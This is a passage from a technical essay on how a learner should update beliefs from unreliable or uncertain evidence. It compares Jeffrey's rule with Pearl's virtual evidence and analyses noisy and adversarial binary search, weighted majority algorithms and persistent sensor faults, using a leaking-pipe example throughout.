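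A learner might therefore try to save h by inventing, after seeing the reports, a fault that produces exactly those reports. Such a fault usually has a low prior probability. Five yes-or-no answers can form 32 patterns, and the learner usually has no reason to favour one before the answers arrive. If the learner divides its probability for faults equally among 32 faults, each of which produces one pattern, the fault that fits gets a likelihood of 1 but only 1/32 of the prior. Together, the 32 faults then explain the reports no better than a sensor that answers at random. Gershman makes the same two points more generally: a new auxiliary hypothesis matters only if it had appreciable probability beforehand, and a more complex theory is penalised for its flexibility. The penalty works only if the engineer sets the fault model and its prior before seeing the data.

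He also replies to the charge that Bayesian accounts can fit anything. A prior and likelihoods that are measured or imposed independently allow only one correct posterior, so a learner that reports a different one fails the test.

None of this solves the problem of a fault that was plausible in advance and perfectly imitates the contrary evidence, like the jammed sensor. More reports of the same kind cannot settle the matter, but a check with a known answer can. In the 1920s, Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for flashes, which indicated charged particles, and saw them, while Rutherford's assistants, in a similar experiment, did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then had Pettersson's assistants watch the screen when no particles could have been emitted, and they reported flashes at the same rate.

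## Entering evidence that is itself uncertain

The pipe sensor has so far answered yes or no, but many sources give a degree of confidence instead. For example, a technician might listen at the pipe and say "I'm 90% sure it's not in 1–4", or a program that analyses sound recordings might output 0.1 for "in 1–4". The learner has to decide what such a number means before it can update. Jeffrey's rule treats the number as the learner's new probability, while Pearl's virtual evidence treats it as the strength of the evidence. The two methods can give widely different results.

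### Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that a learner should adopt the new probability and then adjust its other probabilities to fit. If E is the proposition that the leak is in 1–4, and q is its new probability, then for any hypothesis H:

new P(H) = q × old P(H | E) + (1 − q) × old P(H | not E)

If the leak is in segments 1–4, the probability that it is in segment 3 is 1/4, so with q = 0.1 segment 3 ends up at 0.025. Segment 7 ends up at 0.225. With q = 1 the rule becomes ordinary conditionalization.

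Diaconis and Zabell, in *Updating Subjective Probability*, state that the rule applies only if the learner judges that the input leaves unchanged every probability conditional on E and every probability conditional on not-E. This condition is called rigidity. In the pipe example, rigidity means that the probabilities of segments 1 to 4 keep their proportions to one another, as do those of segments 5 to 8. If the technician doubts segments 1 to 4 because of a hiss near the far end, segment 8 should gain more probability than segment 5, and rigidity fails. The learner then needs an input that distinguishes between those segments.

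The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed virtual evidence in 1988. The learner imagines an extra observation, leaves its content unspecified, and enters only the ratio of its probability if E is true to its probability if E is false. If "90% sure it's not in 1–4" means a ratio of 1:9, each of segments 1 to 4 gets a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of 9. Rescaling gives 0.025 and 0.225 again. A "no" from a sensor with a known error rate of 10% would produce the same update. Like Jeffrey's rule, virtual evidence preserves the proportions within each group, so it depends just as much on rigidity.

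### What happens at the second input

The rules agree here only because the learner started at 50% for segments 1–4. They give different results as soon as another input arrives. Each input in this table is a stated probability that the leak is in segments 1–4. Virtual evidence converts that probability to odds, so 10% becomes 1:9 and 80% becomes 4:1.

| Inputs | Final probability of 1–4, Jeffrey's rule | Final probability of 1–4, virtual evidence |
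|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10%, then 10% | 0.100 | 0.012 |
| 10%, then 80% | 0.800 | 0.308 |
| 80%, then 10% | 0.100 | 0.308 |
| 10%, then 50% | 0.500 | 0.100 |

If a second technician examines the pipe independently and is also 90% sure, the learner should become more confident. With virtual evidence, the learner multiplies 1 : 9 by 1 : 9 to get 1 : 81, or a probability of about 0.012. With Jeffrey's rule, entering 0.1 again changes nothing. To use the rule correctly, the learner would have to work out the combined figure of 0.012 first and enter that.

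If the second technician has only read the first one's notes, 0.1 is the right answer, and using virtual evidence counts the same observation twice. The figure is 10% in both cases, so the learner needs to know where it came from.

The result of Jeffrey's rule also depends on the order of the inputs. When two inputs concern the same proposition, the later one overwrites the earlier. Order can also matter when the propositions overlap. Suppose one input sets the probability of segments 1–4 to 10% and another sets the probability of segments 1 and 2 to 50%. In that order, the learner ends with 53% on segments 1–4, but in the reverse order it ends with 10%.

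Wagner argues that this has caused needless concern. Learning the same thing twice means receiving the same Bayes factor (the ratio of new odds to old odds) twice, and the resulting probabilities need not match. Bayes factors can arrive in any order because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. The multiplier has to be a ratio of odds. Jeffrey once published an account of successive updates based on ratios of probabilities, and *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* (Wagner, 2021) identifies an error in it.

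Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, reach a similar conclusion about opinions. A reader who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning comes across a columnist who says 80%. Averaging gives 60%, while multiplying the odds, 2 : 3 by 4 : 1, gives 8 : 3, or about 73%. The reader then revises related opinions by Jeffrey's rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among methods of combining two opinions that meet four conditions, only multiplying the odds always makes the order irrelevant:

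- If the columnist says 50%, a reader who starts higher ends higher.
- Two people at 50% stay at 50%.
- The result does not jump as an opinion changes smoothly.
- Swapping the two opinions makes no difference.

The last condition suits only people who are equally competent and well informed, as they acknowledge.

### Does the stated confidence already include the prior?

Suppose the learner initially gives segments 1–4 a probability of only 20% because they are newer, and the technician again says 10%. If the technician has already taken the segments' age into account, the learner should move to 10%, using Jeffrey's rule. Entering the figure as virtual evidence would count the prior twice. If the figure reflects only what the technician heard, the learner should enter it as virtual evidence, which moves the odds from 1 : 4 to 1 : 36, a probability of 2.7%. Jeffrey's rule would discard the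 prior in this case.

A source's output may also include a prior that differs from the learner's. A program trained on records in which a quarter of the leaks were in 1–4 may have that share built into its output. If so, its 10%, or odds of 1 : 9, includes prior odds of 1 : 3. Dividing 1 : 9 by those prior odds leaves a likelihood ratio of 1 : 3 for the recording itself, so the learner should move from 1 : 4 to 1 : 12, or 7.7%.

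In *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, Chan and Darwiche (2003) ask how to specify uncertain evidence. In the 2005 journal version, as quoted in Jacobs's *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018), they answer that Jeffrey's rule requires the effect of accepting the evidence on belief, which depends on earlier beliefs as well as on the evidence, while Pearl's method requires only the strength of the evidence. Other writers call these specifications "all things considered" and "nothing else considered", respectively.

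Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correction and Pearl's as improvement. Correction suits a surprising new state of affairs that the learner must adjust to, or a group of programs in which one is instructed to adopt another's belief. Improvement suits additional information that the learner combines with what it already believes. Jacobs admits that this guidance is vague, but a mathematical difference between the rules provides a practical test. Jeffrey's rule changes nothing when the input matches what the learner already predicts, while Pearl's changes nothing when the input favours neither side. A designer can therefore check what the source outputs when it has no information. If it outputs 50% whatever the learner believed before, its figures are suitable as virtual evidence under Pearl's rule. Jeffrey's rule would replace the learner's belief with that uninformative 50%, as the last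 row of the table shows.

The choice between Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's virtual evidence matters most when the prior is far from even. In Jacobs's example, 1% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule takes 80% of the 15% chance of disease after a positive result and 20% of the 0.1% chance after a negative one, giving 12%. Virtual evidence gives 3%, because it treats the 80% as evidence favouring a positive result by 4 to 1. Only about 6% of results are positive, so that evidence makes a positive result only about 20% probable. In a similar example, someone is 70% sure of having heard a burglar alarm, and the chance of a burglary is 69% by Jeffrey's rule and 2% by virtual evidence.

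Munk, Mead and Wood (2023), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, take a firmer position and match each rule to a kind of statement. If the source gives a probability distribution for the quantity itself, they recommend Jeffrey's rule. If it says how well each possible value would explain the evidence, they recommend virtual evidence. They use a third method, distributional evidence, when the source describes how an exactly measured quantity varies under fixed conditions. They present these pairings as proposals about how to read statements, not as fundamental truths.

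A reported measurement can often be interpreted in two ways. A ball's fall time of "0.5 ± 0.05 seconds" can mean that the true time is probably near 0.5, or that stopwatch readings scatter by 0.05 around the true time. Munk and colleagues note that physicists often assume Gaussian errors without specifying how the error relates to the process that produced the data. In their simulation of a planet orbiting a distant star, the choice of updating rule significantly changed the inferred orbital period but hardly affected the other orbital parameters.

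They also prove that virtual evidence can always be added to an existing model, while Jeffrey's inputs may contradict it. Their condition for avoiding a contradiction implies that the probabilities the learner expects to receive must average to its present probability. If the learner gives 1–4 a probability of 50% but knows that the source will say either 10% or 40%, the average must be below 50%. The learner therefore already expects its probability to fall, so either its model or its reading of the source is wrong. Munk and colleagues recommend revising the model or getting better data in such cases, but say that checking the full condition is usually infeasible.

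### Must an observation make anything certain?

Virtual evidence treats an uncertain input as a definite observation whose content is not described. Jeffrey doubted that learning always has this form. His wider view, radical probabilism, is that a person can learn without becoming certain of any fact.

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey discusses an example from Diaconis and Zabell. A listener is about to hear a record of an actor reading Shakespeare, and knows that the actor is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Before the record starts, the listener gives each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, the listener is about 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound justify this change, but the listener can't describe them in a sentence and wouldn't recognise the right sentence if somebody else wrote it. The listener therefore has no proposition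 that they are prepared to condition on. Jeffrey argues that this is not irrational, since people recognise friends' faces, handwriting and familiar foods in the same way.

The listener can still update other opinions, such as whether the reader loved Vivien Leigh, which is probable if he is Olivier and improbable if he is Gielgud. Hearing the voice doesn't change either conditional probability, so rigidity holds. The new probability that he loved her is the average of the two, weighted 0.1 for Olivier and 0.9 for Gielgud.

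The usual reply is that one can always condition on a richer report. A listener who can't describe the voice itself can condition on having had a certain experience, or on having become 90% sure. Pettigrew and Weisberg agree that readers who can condition on the columnist having said 80% should do so. But a reader may never have considered how probable that statement would be if the candidate were going to win or lose, and the full calculation can be demanding. They also show that if the columnist's opinion bears on other matters only through the election result, the reader loses nothing by splitting the calculation into two steps, first conditioning on the opinion to get a new probability for the result and then applying Jeffrey's rule to everything else.

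The reply is stronger for someone building a learner than for the listener, because the program can store the exact number or words it received. Suppose records show that the technician says "90% sure it's not in 1–4" in 12% of cases where the leak is there and in 36% of cases where it isn't. The correct ratio is then 1 : 3, and the statement should lower an even prior to 25% instead of 10%. This method corrects for overconfidence by treating the stated confidence as one more report to model. It requires data to estimate how often the source gives each answer. Without such data, the learner has to accept the source's own assessment of how strong the evidence is.

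### A failure that the learner could foresee

The standard defence of both Jeffrey's rule and conditionalization is a Dutch book argument. A person who follows Jeffrey's rule avoids sure losses, but Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, shows that they can still become nearly certain of something false.

Freya, a microbiologist, knows that her sample contains either strain A or strain B. A chemical characteristic is present in 75% of the parts of strain A and in every part of strain B. The sample is in fact strain B. Freya starts out giving each strain a probability of 50%, then inspects 40 different parts, each time becoming 70% sure that the characteristic is present. She leans the right way every time, but if she updates by Jeffrey's rule, she ends up about 99% sure of strain A.

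Before the first inspection, the characteristic has a probability of 87.5%, the average of 75% for strain A and 100% for strain B. Entering 70% lowers that figure, which favours strain A. The 30% chance of absence goes entirely to strain A, and the probability of strain B falls to 40%. Entering "10%" a second time for the same pipe segments changed nothing, but Freya inspects a new part each time, so her probabilities keep changing. Even if she had started 99% sure of strain B, two inspections would have reduced that to 53%.

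Trpin proves that this happens for any prior when the stated confidence is no higher than the lowest likelihood any hypothesis gives to the characteristic. Freya would have to be more than 87.5% sure each time for strain B to end up ahead. Varying the confidence does not remove the problem. In an example with five strains, which show the characteristic in 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of parts, the true strain is the one that always shows it. If Freya's confidence alternates between 90% and 60%, she becomes 99% sure of the 75% strain after 250 inspections.

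One objection is that the evidence was misleading, because each inspection made the characteristic less probable than Freya had expected. Trpin replies that she always considered the true outcome more likely than the false one, and that the rule confirms her level of confidence when she wants to know about the bacteria. The objection is right if 70% is her opinion after taking everything into account. But somebody who expected 87.5% and keeps ending up at 70% has either seen signs of absence or left out the prior.

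If 70% describes only how the part looked, entering it as virtual evidence solves the problem. A ratio of 7 : 3 for presence gives strain B a likelihood of 0.7 and strain A a likelihood of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Each inspection then favours strain B by 7 to 6, and after 40 of them Freya is 99.8% sure of the truth. The condition from Munk and colleagues also reveals the error in advance, since a learner at 87.5% cannot consistently expect every input to be 70%. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* argues that the expected value of free evidence entered as virtual evidence is never negative, by the learner's own prior.

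### Yablo's argument against rigidity

Freya's difficulty arises even though rigidity holds. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) argues that rigidity often fails, including in ordinary conditionalization, because how a person learns something can change the probabilities conditional on it.

Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and we learn that at least one landed heads. Conditionalization gives a probability of 1/3 that both did, because three of the four equally likely outcomes remain. This is correct if someone behind a curtain announces only that the coins did not both land tails. Suppose instead that we see the left-hand coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other stays hidden. We again learn that at least one landed heads, but the probability that both did is now 1/2. If we see a coin showing heads on two occasions and think it equally likely that we saw the same coin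 twice or saw both coins, the probability is 3/4. In all three cases we become certain that at least one coin landed heads, but in the last two the probability of two heads conditional on that proposition has changed.

In Yablo's rule, active conditioning, the learner assigns probabilities to what the observation may have shown, then averages the old conditional probabilities with those weights. For the left-hand coin, we saw either Al's heads or Betty's, each with probability 1/2. Either way, the hidden coin has a 1/2 chance of heads, so the result is 1/2. Active conditioning applies a form of Jeffrey's rule to what the observation showed, so it still assumes rigidity at that finer level.

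An orthodox Bayesian can reply that we learned more than "at least one landed heads" and should condition on everything we learned. Yablo calls this reply a just-so story, because a full description of the circumstances would be bafflingly complex and the learner would need to know its implications in advance. That complaint is fair for vague glimpses but not for the left-hand coin, where "the coin on the left landed heads" is short and gives a probability of 1/2. The case is like the die announcements and the Monty Hall puzzle, in which the learner went wrong by ignoring how the report came about.

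Yablo extends the argument to wording. A doctor says an ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken", which is logically equivalent to "sprained". Most listeners would still think a break more likely, and active conditioning can raise its probability from 50% to 75%. A learner that conditions on the doctor's choice of words can do the same if it has a model of when doctors talk like that. A designer who enters only the content of a message should check whether its wording or its route to the learner also carries information.

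### Neither rule revives a hypothesis at zero

Both rules multiply each old probability by a weight. For a segment in 1–4, Jeffrey's rule can be written as:

new P(segment) = old P(segment) × q ÷ old P(1–4)

Virtual evidence replaces the last two terms with the segment's likelihood, divided by a total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Under either rule, a probability of zero stays zero.

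Suppose the engineer left segment 3 off the list, so it has a prior of zero and the other seven segments have 1/7 each. A technician who has found the right area says "I'm 90% sure it's in 1–4". Jeffrey's rule gives segments 1, 2 and 4 a probability of 0.3 each, and virtual evidence at 9 : 1 gives them 0.29 each. Segment 3, the correct one, stays at zero, so an accurate input has made the learner more confident in three wrong segments.

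If segments 1 to 4 all have probability zero, virtual evidence leaves them at zero. Jeffrey's rule is undefined in this case because it would divide by their combined probability, so Jeffrey requires every alternative in the input to have a positive probability before the update. Restoring an eliminated segment therefore requires a method other than these two rules.

Uncertain inputs can also create hard zeros. If a program rounds a probability of 0.0004 to 0.00 and the learner enters that figure, Jeffrey's rule eliminates all four segments, and so does virtual evidence at 0 : 1. A designer can prevent this by keeping more decimal places and giving every input a minimum above zero, based on how often the source is wrong when it reports certainty.

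## Weighting hypotheses instead of eliminating them

In many searches the learner chooses its own questions, as the engineer with the leaking pipe does when deciding which segments to ask about next. Elimination is fastest in these searches, because a good question halves the number of hypotheses. A false answer also does the most damage in them, because the learner then asks all its remaining questions about the wrong half.

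*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses three ways of searching a finite list of hypotheses with yes-or-no questions. To compare them, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, and the learner can ask whether the true one is in any group it chooses. A sensor answers wrongly 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, even when the learner repeats a question.

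### Halving the list

Generalised binary search asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, removes those inconsistent with the answer, and repeats until one is left. With 1,024 hypotheses, this takes exactly ten questions. The true hypothesis remains only if all ten answers are correct, and the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Otherwise, the learner becomes certain of a false hypothesis with no warning, as in the pipe example.

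Often no question splits the list evenly. If a sensor can test only one pipe segment at a time, each "no" removes a single segment, and searching 1,024 segments can take 1,023 questions. Nowak's theorem for error-free answers uses two quantities to describe how good the available questions are:

- The imbalance c runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if some mix of questions would make every hypothesis answer "yes" as often as "no".
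- The step size k is the number of hypotheses whose answers may change as the learner moves from one question to a neighbouring one. Such steps must connect every question to every other.

The search then takes at most log N ÷ log(1/λ) questions, rounded up, where N is the number of hypotheses and λ is the larger of (1 + c)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2). If the learner is looking for a position on a line and asks "Is it beyond this point?", c is 0 and k is 1, so λ is 2/3 and the bound is 18 questions for 1,024 positions. This is loose, since ordinary binary search needs only ten, but the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

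### Asking each question several times

The simplest protection is to ask each question R times, accept the majority answer and then eliminate as before. Let n be the number of questions that an error-free search would need, and α the highest error rate of any question, which must be below one half. Nowak proves that the learner finds the truth with a probability of at least:

1 − n × e^(−R × (1/2 − α)²)

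For 99% confidence with n = 10 and α = 0.1, R must be at least ln(1,000) ÷ 0.16, or 43.2. The learner therefore asks each question 44 times, for a total of 440 queries. If it doesn't know n in advance, it has to assume the worst case, n = 1,024, and ask each question 73 times.

These figures are upper bounds, and the real requirement is much lower. Asking each of the ten questions nine times takes 90 answers. Under the binomial distribution, each majority is then wrong with a probability of 0.09%, so all ten are correct with a probability of 99.1%. The learner can also stop repeating a question once five answers agree, since the remaining ones could not change the majority. This reduces the average to about 56 answers and leads to the same decisions.

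Repetition is still wasteful because the learner puts as much effort into each early question as into the last and ignores the size of each majority. A 5–0 majority is stronger evidence than a 5–4 majority, but both eliminate the same hypotheses.

### Multiplying by β and 1 − β

In Nowak's soft-decision method, the learner never removes a hypothesis. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that disagrees by β, a constant between 0 and 1/2, and the weight of every hypothesis that agrees by 1 − β, then rescales the weights. This update is Bayes' rule with an assumed error rate of β, as in the pipe example, where β = 0.1. The learner then asks about the group whose weight is closest to half the total.

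If the hypotheses start with equal weights, their ranking depends only on how many answers contradict each one. β affects how confident the learner is, and therefore which question it asks next.

Nowak's guarantee requires β to be larger than α, so the learner must assume more errors than the sensor makes. An example with two hypotheses shows why. If β and α are both 0.1, nine answers in ten divide the odds against the truth by 9, and one in ten multiplies them by 9. The average multiplier is 0.9/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1, so the average odds stay the same. With β = 0.25 and α still 0.1, the answers divide or multiply the odds by 3, and the average multiplier is 0.6.

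Nowak's proof tracks these average odds, so it does not cover β = α. This is a limitation of the proof, not of exact Bayesian updating. With β = 0.1, the odds against the truth usually fall faster than with β = 0.25, but rare runs of false answers raise them so much that the average stays at 1.

For the method as described, Nowak proves only that the final probability of error is no higher than the initial odds against the truth. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses those odds are 1,023 to 1, so the guarantee is empty. A small change produces a useful one. When two neighbouring questions lean strongly in opposite directions, the learner picks between them at random. If β is larger than α and the step size k is 1, the probability of naming the wrong hypothesis after n questions is then at most:

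N × (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ = min{(1 − c)/2, 1/4} × (1 − β(1 − α)/(1 − β) − α(1 − β)/β)

This λ measures progress per question and differs from the λ in the elimination theorem. When the learner can ask about any group, c is 0 and k is 1. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.25, λ is then 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, and 110 questions guarantee 99% confidence. Nowak's simpler version of the bound, N × e^(−λn), gives 116 questions.

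### How few questions could be enough

An answer that is wrong with probability p carries at most 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information, which is 0.531 bits for p = 0.1. Identifying one of 1,024 hypotheses takes 10 bits, so the learner needs at least about 19 questions (10 ÷ 0.531).

This is only the leading term in the number of questions, and it leaves out the extra questions needed to become confident. If one hypothesis has reached 50% and the learner asks about it alone, it needs three more confirming answers than contrary ones to pass 99%, which takes about four questions on average. A good method should therefore need twenty-something questions in total.

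*Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) proves a bound of this size for a related problem. The learner names a point in a network, and the answer either confirms that it is the target or gives a direction towards the target. If there are 1,024 equally likely targets and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a learner using Bayesian updating reaches 99% confidence after at most 33 questions on average.

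They also found a flaw in an earlier proof for noisy binary search. The proof selected questions by their position on the line and treated the errors in the answers as independent, but the learner chooses positions based on earlier answers, so the selection carries information about past errors. Anyone who estimates a sensor's error rate from questions the learner chose can make the same mistake.

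| Method, with 1,024 hypotheses and 10% independent errors | Questions | Chance of finding the truth | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 10 | 35% | Exact |
| Majority of 44 answers | 440 | At least 99% | Upper bound |
| Majority of 9 answers | 90 | 99.1% | Exact |
| Repeating until 5 answers agree | 56 on average | 99.1% | Exact |
| Soft weights, β = 0.25 | 110 | At least 99% | Upper bound |
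| Capacity of the answers | 19 | Not specified | Leading term only |

The guarantee of 110 for soft weights was derived through several loose steps, so it doesn't show that they do worse than nine repeats, for which the count of 90 is exact. As the list grows, Nowak's bound for soft weights increases in proportion to log N, and the bound for repetition increases by a further logarithmic factor.

In *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013) show that Nowak's way of choosing questions is not always the best. For each hypothesis, their learner calculates how much its predicted answer differs from what all the other hypotheses together predict. It averages these differences by current weight, asks the question with the highest average, and stops when one hypothesis passes the required confidence. The method also works with more than two possible answers and with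 errors that are more common in one direction. It requires a known sensor model in which the ratio between any two likelihoods is finite, so no observation can eliminate a hypothesis by giving it zero likelihood.

### Errors in any pattern

All these calculations assume that errors occur at random. Another line of work makes no assumption about when errors occur, but offers a different guarantee. The learner does not choose questions. Before each report, every hypothesis predicts what the report will be, and the learner uses these predictions to make its own. The aim is for the learner to make few mistakes, meaning predictions that disagree with the report.

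The halving algorithm predicts whatever the majority of the surviving hypotheses predict, then eliminates those that were wrong. Each mistake it makes eliminates at least half of the surviving hypotheses, so if it starts with N hypotheses and one of them is always right, it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 10 for 1,024 hypotheses. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) points out that once every hypothesis has made a mistake, none is left to base a prediction on.

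Their weighted majority algorithm keeps every hypothesis. It starts each with a weight of 1, predicts the outcome with more total weight behind it, and multiplies the weight of each wrong hypothesis by a fixed factor. Charikar's *Learning from Experts* (2013) gives a short proof for a factor of 1/2. Let M be the number of mistakes the learner makes and m the number made by the best hypothesis.

The total weight starts at N. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong prediction. That part halves, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After M mistakes it is at most N × (3/4)^M. The best hypothesis alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Therefore:

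(1/2)^m ≤ N × (3/4)^M

M ≤ (m + log₂ N) ÷ log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

The proof works by counting how often the weights shrink and uses no probabilities. A hypothesis's final weight does not depend on the order of its mistakes. If the true hypothesis predicts every truthful report correctly, its mistakes are exactly the false reports. With 1,024 hypotheses and ten false reports, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes, however long the series is and even if an adversary times the false reports to do the most harm.

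This protection weakens the guarantee when there are no false reports, from at most 10 mistakes with the halving algorithm to at most 24. Halving the weight of a wrong hypothesis is the same as Bayesian updating with an assumed error rate of one third, so the learner is slow to trust even a hypothesis with a perfect record.

An adversary can force a learner that doesn't randomize its predictions to make at least twice as many mistakes as the best hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis always predicts "yes" and another always predicts "no". The adversary can contradict the learner every time, while the better of the two hypotheses is wrong at most half the time. The learner can do better by picking a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copying its prediction. Charikar shows that the expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.39m + 2 ln N with a factor of 1/2,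 or 1.15m + 4 ln N with a factor of 3/4. For ten false reports, the first bound gives about 28 mistakes instead of 48. Both bounds hold only if whoever sets the report cannot see the random choice first.

Weights can still become very small. If the world changes after a thousand reports, the hypothesis that is now correct may have lost weight for hundreds of earlier mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore describe a variant that stops reducing a weight once it falls to a set fraction of the average weight. With 1,024 hypotheses, a factor of 1/2 and a floor of one tenth of the average, the learner makes at most 3.1 × (m + 14.3) mistakes in each stretch of reports, where m is the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes in that stretch. The learner does not need to know when one stretch ends and the next begins.

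These bounds limit mistakes in predicting reports, not mistakes about the world. A learner that correctly predicts a false report is wrong about the truth, so with k false reports, it can make up to k more mistakes about the world than the bound. The bounds also don't guarantee that the true hypothesis ends with the most weight. If a rival makes the same predictions except in three cases, and the reports are false in two of those three, the rival ends with more weight than the true hypothesis.

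### Twenty questions with a liar

If the learner can again choose its questions and knows that at most k answers are false, it can find the truth with certainty. Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam posed this problem as a guessing game in which the answerer may lie up to k times.

Counting the possible answer sequences gives a lower bound on the number of questions. With at most one lie among q answers, each hypothesis can produce q + 1 sequences, one with no lie and one for each place the lie could be. No two hypotheses may share a sequence, so N hypotheses require N × (q + 1) ≤ 2^q. For 1,024 hypotheses, this requires at least 14 questions, and an error-correcting code shows that 14 are enough. Asking each of the ten original questions three times would take 30.

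In the pipe example, the same count gives six questions for eight segments. Besides the three original ones, the learner can ask "Is it in 1, 2, 7 or 8?", "Is it in 1, 3, 6 or 8?" and "Is it in 1, 4, 5 or 8?" The true answers for any two segments then differ on at least three of the six questions. If the leak is in segment 3 and one answer is false, segment 3 conflicts with only that answer, while every other segment conflicts with at least two.

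*The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best strategy for finding one of N items despite k lies needs roughly log₂ N + k log₂ log₂ N questions. Each lie therefore adds about log₂ log₂ N questions, or 3.3 when N is 1,024. Asking every question 2k + 1 times would instead take about (2k + 1) log₂ N questions.

The method needs few extra questions because a lie in a binary search soon becomes easy to detect. Suppose the target is position 300 out of 1,024, and the answerer falsely says that it is above 512. The learner then asks about 768, 640, and 576, and every truthful answer is "below". In an honest search, a run of r identical answers has probability 2^(−r), so the learner checks for such a run after a short delay. If it finds one, it asks the suspicious question 2k + 1 times, takes the majority answer, and restarts from there.

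*On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1994) uses a similar count to improve on weighted majority when the learner knows the limit k. The method replaces each hypothesis with copies, each of which reverses its predictions on a different selection of up to k occasions. One copy of the best hypothesis is then always right, so the halving algorithm can run on the copies without eliminating that copy. The learner doesn't have to list the copies, because a sum of binomial coefficients gives the number that survive for each hypothesis.

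With 1,024 hypotheses, the best of which makes one mistake, this guarantees at most 13 mistakes. Weighted majority guarantees at most 26 with a factor of 1/2, and at most 15 with the best possible factor, about 0.07.

The same paper shows how to protect other learning programs from corrupted labels by using a wrapper that runs several copies of a program on different versions of the feedback. If the program makes at most k mistakes on clean data and r labels are corrupted, a wrapper with exponential weights makes at most about 4.4 × (k + r) mistakes. It doesn't need either number in advance.

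A fixed number of lies is a strong assumption for a long search, and a limit on the share of false answers is often more natural. Dagan and colleagues list three thresholds:

- If the learner has to fix all its questions in advance, it can succeed when at most a quarter of the answers are false.
- If it can adapt its questions, it can succeed when the share is below one third.
- If the limit applies to every initial run of answers as well as to the total, any share below one half is tolerable. The answerer then cannot save up its lies and use them all at once.

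Three hypotheses are enough to show why an adaptive learner can fail when a third of the answers may be false. At first, the answerer gives whichever answer fits at least two of the hypotheses, so each answer contradicts at most one. Once a third of the planned number of answers contradict one hypothesis, the answerer ignores it and divides the remaining contradictions evenly between the other two. Each of those two ends up with at most a third of the answers against it, so either could be true. Random errors are easier to handle, since a learner can overcome any independent error rate below one half.

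Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal (2017), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*, study a mixed case in which answers are wrong at random but an adversary chooses each wrong answer. The adversary's choice matters when a question has more than two possible answers, as in a network search. For a large network, their method needs about as many questions as the capacity calculation requires, so the adversary's choice adds relatively few questions.

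### Errors that recur when the learner asks again

Nowak's guarantees for noisy answers do not cover persistent faults. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) notes that assuming errors are independent each time a question is repeated may suit measurement noise but not every application. Suppose each of the ten questions has a 10% chance of a wrong answer that never changes. Even if the learner asks each one 44 times, its chance of finding the truth is still 35%. Soft weights also fail if the learner repeats questions, as they did with the jammed pipe sensor.

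Asking different questions helps if their errors are independent and enough different questions exist. A learner that can ask about any group of hypotheses has plenty to choose from. But if it is searching for a position on a line and can only ask "Is the target beyond this point?", only one question distinguishes position 300 from position 301. If that question has a 10% chance of a permanently wrong answer, no strategy can reduce the overall probability of error below 10%.

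The six questions about the pipe do tolerate a persistent error if it affects only one of them, because the learner asks each question once. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, generalize this idea by replacing each hypothesis with noisy copies, one for each pattern of errors the sensor might produce. Each copy fixes the answer to every question, so the learner can safely eliminate copies. It stops when all the remaining copies come from the same hypothesis. The errors can be correlated, since the engineer can give a higher prior to copies in which several errors occur together.

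Ordinary generalised binary search chooses questions badly for such a list, because it selects them to identify the exact copy when the learner needs only the original hypothesis. In an example by Golovin and colleagues, n − 1 of n equally likely copies belong to one hypothesis and the last copy belongs to another. Each question tests for a single copy. Asking about the last copy identifies the correct hypothesis immediately, but generalised binary search rates all the questions equally and may need n/2 of them on average.

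Their remedy is to draw a line between every two copies that belong to different hypotheses, with a weight equal to the product of their priors. A line is cut when either of its copies is eliminated, and the learner asks the question that it expects to cut the most weight. The average number of questions is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best strategy, where p is the smallest prior of any copy. With eight segments and seven equally likely copies of each, that factor is about 9, so the guarantee is far looser than Nowak's. The guarantee also depends on the list of error patterns. For a leak in segment 3, a sensor jammed on "no" would answer three of the six pipe questions wrongly, and copies with at most one error don't include that pattern.

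The weighted majority bound remains true under persistent errors but may become useless. If a sensor always misreports the same situation, the true hypothesis makes another mistake each time that situation arises, so m grows with the number of reports. A rival hypothesis that predicts the faulty readings eventually outweighs the true one, and the learner becomes good at predicting what the sensor will report, including its errors.

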